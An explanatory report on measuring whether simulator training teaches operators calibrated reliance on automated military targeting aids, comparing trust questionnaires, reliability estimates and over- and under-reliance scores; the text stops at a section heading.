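# Measuring whether simulator training produces calibrated reliance on automated targeting aids

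## Targeting aids, simulator training and calibrated reliance

An automated targeting aid is software that detects, labels or identifies possible targets in sensor data and passes the results to a human decision-maker, such as a tank gunner, drone operator, image analyst or member of an air defense crew. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts automatic target recognition among the AI functions already routine in Ukraine.

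Automated targeting aids make mistakes, so operators have to learn when to follow them. A simulator lets instructors teach this without live weapons and control what operators see and how often the aid fails. The training aims for calibrated reliance, which means relying on the aid according to how likely it is to be right in the case at hand and how serious each possible error would be. It is hard to show that training has achieved this, partly because an operator who always follows a good aid will also get most answers right.

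### One simulated contact

In an invented example, a gunner in a simulated armored vehicle watches a thermal image. A warm shape appears about 1,800 meters away, half behind a hedge. The targeting aid draws a box around the shape and labels it "hostile armored vehicle".

The gunner now has the label and the image, and can get more information by zooming in, switching to the daylight camera or asking another crew what they see. Verification means checking the aid's output against independent information in this way. It takes seconds, during which a real enemy could fire. The gunner then accepts the label and reports a target, rejects it, or holds off and keeps watching.

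The simulator logs the label, when it appeared, any use of the zoom or the second camera, the gunner's decision and how long it took. It also has a scenario file, which the gunner cannot see, with the object's true identity. Suppose the aid labels an object an enemy vehicle, but the file lists it as a farm tractor with a warm engine. A gunner who accepts the label has over-relied on the aid, and a gunner who rejects it has made a correct override (an override is a final decision that differs from the aid's advice). If the object were an enemy vehicle, accepting the label would be correct and rejecting it would be under-reliance.

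On a battlefield, nobody may ever learn a vehicle's true identity, because it drives off or burns, or the unit moves on. Service records can therefore be used to measure how often operators agreed with the aid, but often not whether they should have. This is the main argument for measuring reliance in a simulator, where the true identity is known. The drawback is that the scenario's designers decide what the gunner sees and how often the aid is wrong.

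### Trust, reliance and the errors

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 publications, adopts Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is acting on the aid's output, whatever the operator feels about it.

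In his lecture *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens, a psychologist at Colorado State University, says the correlation between trust and reliance (which he calls dependence) is positive but often low. People ignore an aid they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and they use an aid they distrust if the workload is high or a supervisor insists. Soldiers probably often use aids they distrust for these reasons. Wickens cites only one study for the low correlation, but his advice seems sound that trust, though easy to measure, should not be used as a substitute for reliance. The simulator's log records reliance, whereas questionnaires, including the Army's trust surveys, measure trust.

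(Some authors divide the words differently. Wischnewski and colleagues reserve "reliance" for inanimate objects, whose failure does not feel like a betrayal, and "trust" for cases where people credit the machine with intentions. That distinction is of little help to someone reading a simulator log.)

Misuse is a pattern of relying on automation too much, and disuse is a pattern of neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Both terms go back to a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Wischnewski and colleagues tie misuse to over-trust and disuse to under-trust. Over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice) are the individual decisions that make up these patterns, and an instructor can count them.

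An aid can also mislead an operator by reporting nothing. Suppose a second vehicle stands beyond the hedge, the aid does not mark it, and the gunner never scans that part of the image. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, class this as an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. An error of commission is following an incorrect direction from the automation, as with the tractor. Researchers often call acting on an alert "compliance", and some of them use "reliance" for acting on the aid's silence, so the meaning of "reliance" needs checking in each paper. If the aid labels every object in a scenario, operators can commit errors of commission but not of omission, so the session does not test for that second kind of over-reliance.

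### Why the average is not enough

Lee and See define calibration as "how well trust matches the true capabilities of the automation" (quoted in Wischnewski and colleagues). Wickens graphs the same idea, with the aid's reliability (one minus its failure rate) on the horizontal axis and the human's trust and dependence on the vertical axis. Operators who depend on the aid more than its reliability warrants are complacent, while those who depend on it less ignore it or turn it off.

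The graph compares two overall levels, and an operator can match them perfectly without improving on the aid. For example, an aid might label 90 of 100 contacts correctly, and a gunner might accept 90 of its labels. If the gunner picks those 90 at random, they will on average accept 81 right labels and 9 wrong ones, and reject 9 right labels and 1 wrong one. If the only choice is "target" or "not a target", rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, so the gunner is correct on 82 contacts, compared with 90 if they had accepted every label. A second gunner who rejects exactly the ten wrong labels also accepts 90 percent of the labels, but is correct on all 100 contacts.

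The two gunners differ in what they know about the individual case. The second gunner might see the tractor's wheels, or know that the aid does badly with objects behind vegetation. Wickens lists the conditions under which automation fails among the things to teach people before they use it. If neither the image nor the training contains such a clue, gunners cannot calibrate their reliance case by case, and the best they can do is treat every case the same way. A poor score may therefore reflect simulator images too crude to reveal the aid's errors rather than a fault in the training.

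Calibrated reliance also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If engaging a non-target is four times as bad as missing a target, an operator should act on a "target" label only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. A gunner who rejects a label that is probably correct may therefore still be calibrated.

### Two rates that share a name

People discussing simulator sessions often speak of "the base rate", by which they may mean either the aid failure rate (the share of cases in which the aid is wrong) or target prevalence (the share of cases in which a real target is present). An instructor can change one without changing the other.

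In an illustration with invented numbers, an aid correctly labels 90 percent of targets and 90 percent of other contacts, so its failure rate is 10 percent at any prevalence. It labels 1,000 contacts in a training session where half are targets, and 1,000 on a patrol where one in fifty is a target.

| | Training session | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Targets labeled "target" | 450 | 18 |
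| Non-targets labeled "target" | 50 | 98 |
| Aid failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of "target" labels that are right | 90% | about 16% |
| Share of "not a target" labels that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

The aid's "target" label is right nine times in ten in the simulator but only about once in six on patrol, even though the aid is no worse there. The share of a given label that is correct, called its predictive value, changes with the prevalence of targets. A gunner who learned to accept "target" labels on sight in the simulator, where doing so was right, would badly over-rely on them on patrol.

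The failure rate can also change while prevalence stays the same. If the patrol's prevalence stays at 2 percent and the aid improves until it is right on 98 percent of both targets and non-targets, the failure rate falls from 10 percent to 2, and a "target" label is now right about half the time. A reader can't work out any of this from a session report that gives only "the base rate". These calculations also don't account for people becoming less watchful when failures and targets are rare.

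### Why armed forces want a measurement

Armed forces present the operator as the safeguard against the aid's mistakes, so the value of that safeguard depends largely on the share of mistakes that operators catch. That share has become a more pressing concern in the United States. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. The new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under either description, a person has to notice when the software has picked the wrong object.

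Kahn and colleagues use the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example of people following incorrect directions from automation, and the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as an example of harm from a bias against automation. They attribute the difference to doctrine, training and certification, and argue that choices in these areas can build a bias into an organization. If they are right, a service can unintentionally train its operators into either error, and asking operators whether they feel confident would not reveal it.

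The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the military departments to certify that operators' training in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics lets them exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The departments must also periodically review whether that training gives operators an understanding of the system's limitations under realistic operational conditions, including adversary action.

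The directive makes a senior official responsible for minimum reliability thresholds for the autonomy, but it contains no measure of reliance and no pass mark for operators. "Understanding" is also a weak standard, because a gunner can pass a written test on the aid's weakness with half-hidden objects and still accept the tractor as a target.

Whether the directive covers an aid depends on how the aid is built. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets and cue them to operators, as long as the operator decides whether to engage, so it covers an aid inside a tank's fire control. The directive applies only to weapon systems, which arguably excludes a stand-alone program that analysts use to nominate targets. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs force. A stricter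 rule requires senior officials to verify before fielding that training demonstrably allows operators to exercise judgment. That rule applies only to certain autonomous weapon systems and exempts purely semi-autonomous ones, so the certificate is the requirement that matters for most targeting aids.

All of this wording dates from January 2023, and a revision is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that he was concerned a rapid update might compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. On 24 July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still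 described the update as pending. The 90 days ended on 3 September. No report of a new text had turned up by early October 2026, though one may exist.

### Three questions for a measurement

Evidence for such a certificate has to show whether the operator can tell good advice from bad. This requires a session that contains both kinds of advice, a record of which advice was correct, and separate counts of the operator's responses to each kind. The two gunners with the same 90 percent acceptance rate show why a single agreement figure is not enough.

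A good score at the end of a course is weak evidence that the training worked unless there is a comparison, because operators may have arrived with the skill or learned the quirks of one simulator's images. There is reason to expect only modest effects from training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concluded that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, appears in novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Taken literally, this leaves open the possibility that training reduces the bias without removing it. Wickens recommends exposing trainees to an automation failure so that they do not meet their first one in service.

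The hardest question is whether calibrated reliance learned in a simulator will last in service. Of the 96 publications that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, none reported a field study, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. Wickens gives the example of a failure that occurs 0.1 percent of the time across all users but that a typical user never sees. An operator may well see more failures of the aid in one afternoon of training than in years of service.

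## Trust questionnaires and reliability estimates

After a simulator session, an instructor can ask the gunner how much they trust the aid. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, doesn't require the simulator's log, and works just as well in the field, where nobody may know which labels were right. But it measures an attitude, so an instructor who uses it to assess reliance has to assume that gunners who report more trust also rely on the aid more.

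### How the main scales work

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, reports that the scale researchers use most often is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. The checklist has 12 statements, which the operator rates from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive. The other seven are positive, for example that the system is dependable. Researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1 and a 6 becomes a 2, and add up all 12 for a total between 12 and 84.

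Adding the positive statements and the reverse-scored distrust statements into one total assumes that distrust is just the absence of trust. Spain and colleagues tested this in 2008 and found that trust and distrust behave as separate but related attitudes. An operator who marks 4 on all 12 statements scores 48, as does one who marks 6 on every positive statement, 7 on four of the distrust statements and 6 on the fifth. The first is lukewarm about the aid, while the second thinks highly of it but is also deeply suspicious, perhaps because the enemy has learned to fool it. Reporting trust and distrust as two scores distinguishes these operators.

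The same split appears with a targeting aid. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, adapted the checklist for 36 trained military operators who searched sonar images of the sea floor with software that circled possible threats. Trust and distrust statements formed two groups in each of three rounds of answers, although less cleanly in the first. Familiarity with the aid belonged to neither group, so the original total score also includes something that is arguably not trust.

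An earlier test that supported the checklist's two-part structure used a property valuation program that always worked well, so it reveals little about how people answer when a system fails. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) therefore sets up a new test with chatbots and automated vehicles, in one version that works without failures and another that fails. Answers about the failing version matter more for training, because a session that measures reliance has to include errors by the aid.

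Gutzwiller and colleagues reported in 2019 that the checklist also has a positive bias, meaning that answers tend to lean toward trust. If the bias is the same before and after a course, it cancels out when an instructor compares the two scores. But it makes any fixed pass mark, such as "at least 60 out of 84", unreliable.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020, is shorter. It has nine statements, some about how well the operator understands the system and the rest about how well the system performs. The statements on understanding come close to what the Pentagon's directive calls for in training. But they measure the operator's opinion of their own understanding, and a gunner can sincerely agree that they know the aid's limitations and be wrong about them.

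Propensity-to-trust scales measure how much operators trust automation in general, before they encounter the aid. The Adapted Propensity to Trust Questionnaire (Jessup and colleagues, 2019) has six statements, such as "Generally, I trust automated agents", which people rate from 1 to 5. Researchers call the result trait trust, as opposed to the state trust that the checklist measures after a task. In a training study, trait trust is mainly useful as a baseline for checking whether one class arrived more willing to trust automation than another.

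### The Army's survey for armed robots

Researchers validated the general scales mostly on civilians, or on young service members with little operational experience. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that such scales miss what is specific to trusting a weapon in battle. They work at the Army's Armaments Center, which took on the job of measuring soldiers' trust for the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense set up CaTE in 2023 to develop ways to assure that military AI is trustworthy.

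The team collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Wargamed two missions with no robots, then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
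| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them with simulated munitions over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot (6) |

Some of these soldiers saw the machines fail. The live-fire drone trials ended when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned before two of its six users could finish a round of practice.

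The team consulted a major and a sergeant first class at West Point when writing the survey. Soldiers choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for actions that could get people killed, such as staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, covering a flank or carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. Some questions use a scale from 1 to 5, and others are true-or-false or require a short written answer.

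The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. A survey that measures trust should produce one dominant group, or two if distrust is separate. The analysis produced four groups from answers given in the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the engineering event, which together involved 67 soldiers. The first group concerned whether the device follows the mission plan and works properly, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth puzzled the team because it contained positive questions about trust that counted negatively toward the group. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust". They also blamed a few confusing questions, including some that asked two things at once.

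The doubt seems justified, although the fourth group may be less odd than it looks. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, so if all the group's questions counted negatively, it could be trust scored in reverse. Even then, trust would be only one of four things the survey measures. The comparison with a soldier seems to come from the survey's design, since the questions were written around a battle buddy. A soldier can rate a robot below a good rifleman and still know exactly when to use it. The sample was also small for this kind of analysis.

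The article gives no trust scores from any event, but the virtual environment recorded the soldiers' performance and their reliance on the equipment. The team may eventually be able to test whether the survey predicts reliance.

### Do trust scores predict use?

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) have already made that comparison with general scales in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report. They tested 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes on a computer task that combines monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Automation could take over any of these jobs. The aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped.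 The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

The aviators filled in the propensity questionnaire before the trials and the Jian checklist after each one, while the computer logged their use of the automation. Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust, though the result was barely significant (p = .047). Neither kind of trust significantly predicted how long they kept the automation on (all p > .48), whether they switched it on unprompted (p = .74 for trait trust and .99 for state trust), or whether they accepted a prompt (p = .72 and .39).

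Aviators accepted prompts more often when they felt busier, and switched the automation on more readily for tracking and resource management. The automation's reliability made no detectable difference to their use of it. That isn't necessarily poor calibration, because using the automation raised scores overall, and an aviator handling four tasks may be right to hand some over at either level of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels "good enough".

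They conclude that there is a gap between belief and behavior, and that questionnaires alone cannot predict use. The study had only 17 participants, and in a simple correlation a sample of that size needs a value of about 0.48 to reach significance. If the true correlation between trait trust and use were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it roughly four times in five. If it were 0.7, so that trust accounted for about half of the variation in use, the study would detect it about nine times in ten. These figures are rough, because the four repeated trials help somewhat with state trust. The result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link but almost no evidence against a weak one, and it is compatible with the positive but low correlation that Wickens describes. For an instructor, though, a questionnaire can replace the log only if the link is strong.

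The aviators never had to judge whether an object was a target. An earlier study from the same laboratory is closer to the gunner's job. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 22 Army drone operators fly an hour-long mission in the Army's own simulator. An aid alerted them to enemy armored personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each alert. The aid was 90 percent accurate for 11 operators and 70 percent accurate for the other 11.

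Scores on the Jian checklist did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .77). The reported test statistic of 3.0 does not fit that p value, but 0.30 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. A second trust questionnaire also showed no significant difference (p = .82). On two individual questions, however, operators with the better aid were more likely to say that it analyzed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. Both differences are plausible, but with this many questions a few will differ by chance. The pandemic also limited the study to 22 operators instead of the planned 34. The scores cannot show whether the operators hardly noticed the difference between the two aids within an hour, or noticed it and the checklist failed to detect it.

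### Ratings during the mission

A single trust score for a whole mission also doesn't show how trust changed during it. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tried to capture these changes with a 1-to-5 trust scale on a tablet in the cockpit of an F-16 simulator. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, and half had little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions against enemy air defenses while controlling four uncrewed aircraft. For each of five contacts, the tablet showed the confidence level, from combined sensor data, that the contact was a real target and not a decoy. A score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could rate their trust at any time, and the scale blinked after 45 seconds to remind them.

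Trust ratings averaged 3.82 in missions that the researchers classed as having good recommendations and 2.37 in those with bad ones. They correlated at 0.59 with an adapted version of an established questionnaire that participants completed after each mission. So people can report trust in flight, and their ratings rise when the aid is much better and fall when it is much worse.

Scielzo and Lin add that early accuracy anchored trust, and that later changes within a mission did not shift it significantly. If so, an aid that starts a training scenario well could keep its operators' trust after it begins to fail. However, the paper's design table and results text give different accuracy schedules for two of the four missions, so the finding is hard to rely on.

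The link with performance is weaker. The in-flight ratings were not significantly related to how accurately participants classified contacts or how often they followed recommendations, despite a claim to the contrary in the paper's discussion. The post-mission questionnaire correlated with both (0.41 and 0.48). Good recommendations probably raise trust, accuracy and agreement together, so these correlations don't show that trust guided anyone's decisions. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE USA, a training company that funded the study, and their group had developed the rating method.

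Participants were also told after each decision whether the contact had been real, feedback that operators in service seldom get. The main analysis gave extra weight to ratings made soon after this feedback.

### Why a trust score cannot show calibration

An instructor who wants to place a gunner on Wickens's graph of trust against reliability needs to know which trust score corresponds to an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, and no rule for that exists. The checklist's statements don't support a linear mapping of its scores, which run from 12 to 84, onto 0 to 100 percent, which would put a 90 percent aid at about 77. A gunner who rates the aid's integrity 5 out of 7 has not estimated how often it is right, and another gunner with the same opinion might rate it 6.

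The undersea study shows the difficulty. The operators completed three sessions with the aid over about 24 hours awake, the last at seven in the morning after a night without sleep. Their average trust fell from 3.40 out of 7 in the first aided session to 3.20 and then 2.91, while distrust stayed level. Smith and colleagues kept the aid's behavior the same throughout, so those trust levels cannot all have matched it.

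The operators may have started out too trusting and learned better, in which case the fall in trust was an improvement. Or fatigue may have lowered their trust in an aid that deserved a rating of 3.40 or higher. Smith and colleagues lean toward fatigue, partly because ratings of familiarity did not change, but the sessions in which operators were tired always came later, so the design cannot separate fatigue from experience. The trust scores cannot show which rating was right, because there is no correct value to compare them with. The operators also did not act on their declining trust, and accepted about four in five of the aid's correct cues in every session.

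A trust score can still show change in one person. If an instructor makes the aid worse and a gunner's trust goes up, something is wrong, whatever the scale's units. It is also worth asking gunners why they use the aid heavily despite low trust, or rarely despite high trust.

### Asking how often the aid is right

The instructor can avoid the problem of units by asking how many out of 100 labels the aid gave were right. The answer is a percentage, which the instructor can compare with the true one in the scenario file. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) takes this approach to examine how well people estimate a decision aid's reliability, depending on how much they have seen of it and how noticeable its errors are.

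The paper distinguishes sensitivity from calibration. Sensitivity is whether estimates rise and fall with the aid's true reliability (not d', the sensitivity measure in signal detection analysis), and calibration is whether the estimates are correct. Suppose two gunners each work with an aid that is right 70 percent of the time in one session and 90 percent in another. One answers "80 percent" both times. Their errors of +10 and −10 points average to zero, but they have not noticed that the aid changed. The other answers 55 and then 75 percent, which is 15 points too low both times but reflects the whole improvement. An instructor should therefore record the signed error, which shows optimism or pessimism, the absolute error, which shows its size, and the change in estimates between sessions. The first gunner needs practice at spotting the aid's errors, while the second may only need to hear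 the true figure.

Exposure matters because a short session is a small sample. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time, about one gunner in eight will see no errors in 20 labels. A gunner who then estimates the aid's reliability at 100 percent is right about the session but wrong about the aid. It makes sense to score estimates against both the reliability that the designers set and the share of labels that were right in that session, because a gunner who is accurate only about the session needs a longer one.

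The same arithmetic makes it hard to notice an aid getting worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyzes this problem using an experiment with 60 people, in which an aid that started at 75 or 90 percent reliability lost 0, 5 or 10 percent without warning. A fall from 90 to 85 percent means, on average, three errors in 20 labels instead of two. Over 100 labels the average rises from 10 errors to 15, but chance alone would often move the count by three in either direction. Even an operator who caught every error would need a long run of cases to be sure the aid had become less reliable.

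The main weakness of this measure is that operators do not catch every error. If the aid labels a farm tractor as an enemy vehicle and the gunner makes the same mistake, the gunner will count the label as a success. Unless the session later reveals the truth, the estimate will be too high by the errors the gunner missed. Obvious errors can instead make the estimate too low. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid's errors on easy targets reduced people's trust and reliance, even though the aid was perfect on difficult ones.

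One overall percentage is also too coarse, because it hides differences between the aid's two labels and between kinds of terrain. An instructor can ask for a separate estimate for each label and kind of terrain. A gunner who correctly estimates that the aid is right nine times in ten for targets in the open, but only half the time for targets behind hedges, can use that knowledge on the next contact. If the instructor announced the figures at the briefing, the answer may only test memory. A gunner who gives the correct figures may still accept every label under pressure, so the estimates need checking against agreement and override scores.

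### Confidence in one's own calls

Operators can also rate how sure they are of their own decisions. In undersea threat detection this is part of the job, because the ratings help determine which vessels or vehicles go to confirm or neutralize a suspected threat. Smith and colleagues asked operators to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 for every object they marked, and then measured how well the ratings separated correct detections from false alarms. Their statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings separate the two no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

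The value was 0.75 in the first aided session and 0.70 in the last, after a night awake. The evidence for a fall was moderate, with the data about five times as likely if there was a change as if there was none. The operators' confidence in correct detections stayed steady, while their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not decline, and they found about 80 percent of the main targets in every aided session. Fatigue, or something that came with it, appears to have impaired the operators' judgment of their own performance but not the performance itself.

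The aid probably did not cause the steady detection. It gave no measurable benefit when the operators were fresh, none of them searched without it at night, and unaided operators in an earlier study by the same group also maintained their performance overnight. The confidence result is less certain than it appears from the averages because each session had only five main targets, so each operator's figure is based on a few correct detections.

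A rating from 1 to 5 has the same problem of units as a trust score. It can rank an operator's calls, but it cannot show whether a 4 is too confident. A percentage rating can show this, because about nine in ten of the calls that a gunner marks "90 percent sure" should be right. Checking that takes dozens of calls at each level of confidence, which in practice means pooling several sessions. Some of those sessions need to run late at night, because the undersea operators' confidence was least informative after 24 hours awake, when their detection scores still looked normal.

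## Agreement, override and reliance scores

Trust and confidence ratings need to be checked against what operators do with the aid's advice, which the simulator logs. The simplest score to compute from the log is the agreement rate, the share of contacts on which the operator's final decision matches the aid's. The override rate is the share on which they differ, and neither rate accounts for which labels were correct.

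An agreement rate doesn't show whether a gunner overrode the right labels. Suppose an aid labels 200 contacts as target or non-target and gets 180 right. Gunner A accepts every label, so A has 100 percent agreement and is correct on 90 percent of contacts. Gunners B and C each override 20 labels, so both have 90 percent agreement. B picks the 20 at random and is correct on about 82 percent of contacts, while C overrides exactly the 20 wrong labels and is correct on every contact. An instructor who wanted agreement to match the aid's 90 percent reliability would pass B and C and fail A, although A makes fewer mistakes than B.

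### From agreement to error rates

The remedy is to sort the contacts by whether the aid was correct, then count the operator's responses in each group. The counts below are for a fourth, more realistic operator, D, in the same session.

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Aid wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepted, here 5 of 20, or 25 percent. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that the operator rejected, here 15 of 180, or about 8 percent. Each rate has its own denominator, so the many contacts on which the aid was right do not lower the over-reliance rate.

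| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

A and D are correct equally often, so accuracy alone would not separate them either, even though A accepted all the wrong advice and D rejected three-quarters of it. It also helps to compare each operator's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. B accepts 90 percent of both and A accepts 100 percent of both, so neither responds to the aid's errors. D accepts 92 percent of right advice and 25 percent of wrong advice.

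An instructor should fill in a separate table for each label. Rejecting a correct "target" label means missing an enemy, while rejecting a correct "not a target" label may mean firing on a farmer, and a pooled under-reliance rate counts both as the same mistake. If the aid chooses among several labels, the instructor also has to score the final decision separately, because a gunner can correctly reject the label "hostile armored vehicle" for a tractor and then wrongly call it a friendly tank.

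The over-reliance rate is usually the less precise of the two. D's 25 percent is 5 of 20 contacts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent.

The table also doesn't record whether the operator looked at the image. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers commonly define overreliance either as adopting a wrong output or as delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. A gunner who accepts 180 right labels without glancing at the image has arguably overrelied in the second sense 180 times, but every one counts as correct in the table. Only a record of verification, such as use of the zoom or the second camera, would reveal this overreliance.

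### Wrong rate or wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid's recommendation. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same cases and has the same information.

The calculation compares the real person's result with two benchmarks. The first is the best result the ideal decision-maker could achieve. The second is the best result the ideal decision-maker could achieve while following the aid exactly as often as the real person did. The drop from the first benchmark to the second is the loss from relying on the aid at the wrong rate. The drop from the second benchmark to the real person's result is the loss from not telling good advice from bad.

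In a simplified version with the 200 contacts, the ideal decision-maker gets everything right. Anyone who accepts all the labels scores 90 percent, as A did, so A's whole loss of 10 points comes from relying at the wrong rate. Someone who accepts 90 percent of the labels, as B did, could still get everything right by overriding the 20 incorrect ones, so B's whole loss of 18 points comes from the choice of which labels to override. D accepted 170 labels. The best result with 170 acceptances is 95 percent, reached by rejecting all 20 incorrect labels and 10 correct ones. D scored 90 percent, losing 5 points from relying at the wrong rate and 5 from the choice of labels.

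This helps an instructor because the two losses call for different training. A has to start overriding, whereas B already overrides at a sensible rate but needs to learn to recognize the aid's errors. The framework can also weight errors by how serious they are instead of using percent correct, so that engaging a non-target counts for more than missing a target.

The weak point in practice is estimating how well an ideal decision-maker would score. C's perfect score depends on the image revealing every error. If the image reveals only half of the aid's errors, and never casts doubt on a correct label, the best possible score is 95 percent and A's loss shrinks to 5 points. Evaluators have to estimate how much the image reveals, perhaps by giving experts unlimited time with it. If they overestimate it, trainees will look worse than they are.

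### Recording the operator's own decision first

The over-reliance rate also doesn't show whether the aid influenced the gunner's decision. A gunner who would have mistaken the tractor for an enemy vehicle without the aid is scored the same as one who recognized the tractor but then accepted the aid's label.

To measure reliance, researchers have the operator judge the contact without help, see the aid's advice, and then make a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance with objective scores, and 20 of them used this two-step protocol.

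Suppose operator E goes through the 200 contacts in this way.

| E's first decision | Aid | Contacts | E's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | Unchanged on all 140 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched to the aid's answer on 30, stayed wrong on 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Stayed right on 6, switched to the aid's answer on 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Unchanged on all 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of scores for this protocol in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of contacts on which the person switched to the aid's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right. For E that is 30 of 40, or 75 percent. Relative self-reliance is the share on which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong. For E that is 6 of 10, or 60 percent. An operator who always switches scores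 100 and 0, and one who never switches scores 0 and 100, so neither can score well on both.

E was right on 75 percent of contacts without the aid and 88 percent with it, so the aid helped. E would still have done slightly better by accepting every label.

Neither score includes the other 150 contacts, on which E and the aid agreed from the start. If both say "target" and E's final decision is "target", the log is the same whether E obeyed the aid, ignored it or took it as confirmation. These contacts therefore don't show whether E can tell good advice from bad, though they still affect the outcome. E accepted 14 of the aid's 20 errors, an over-reliance rate of 70 percent, but had made the same mistake unprompted on 10 of the 14. Training in when to doubt the aid might have prevented the other 4 errors. Preventing the 10 shared errors would take better target recognition or a second crew's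 view.

Raees and Papangelis found little consensus on what to report. Sixteen of the 22 studies gave the accuracy of final decisions, 13 an over-reliance rate, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance, 8 an under-reliance rate and 8 plain agreement. The same name can also cover different calculations. The formulas in the review's appendix divide over-reliance and under-reliance by the number of initial disagreements, and count over-reliance only when the person changed a right decision to a wrong one. By those formulas, E's over-reliance is 4 of 50, or 8 percent rather than 70, and under-reliance is 20 percent rather than 6. (The appendix misprints the formula for relative self-reliance, which as printed always equals 1.) A report from a simulator session should therefore give the raw counts.

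This literature also includes few people like the gunner. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people, mostly crowd workers, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews, classifying birds or approving loans, and seven of the 22 simulated the AI. Most of the studies scored one-off interactions, so they provide little evidence of how reliance develops over weeks with the same aid.

### What deciding first costs

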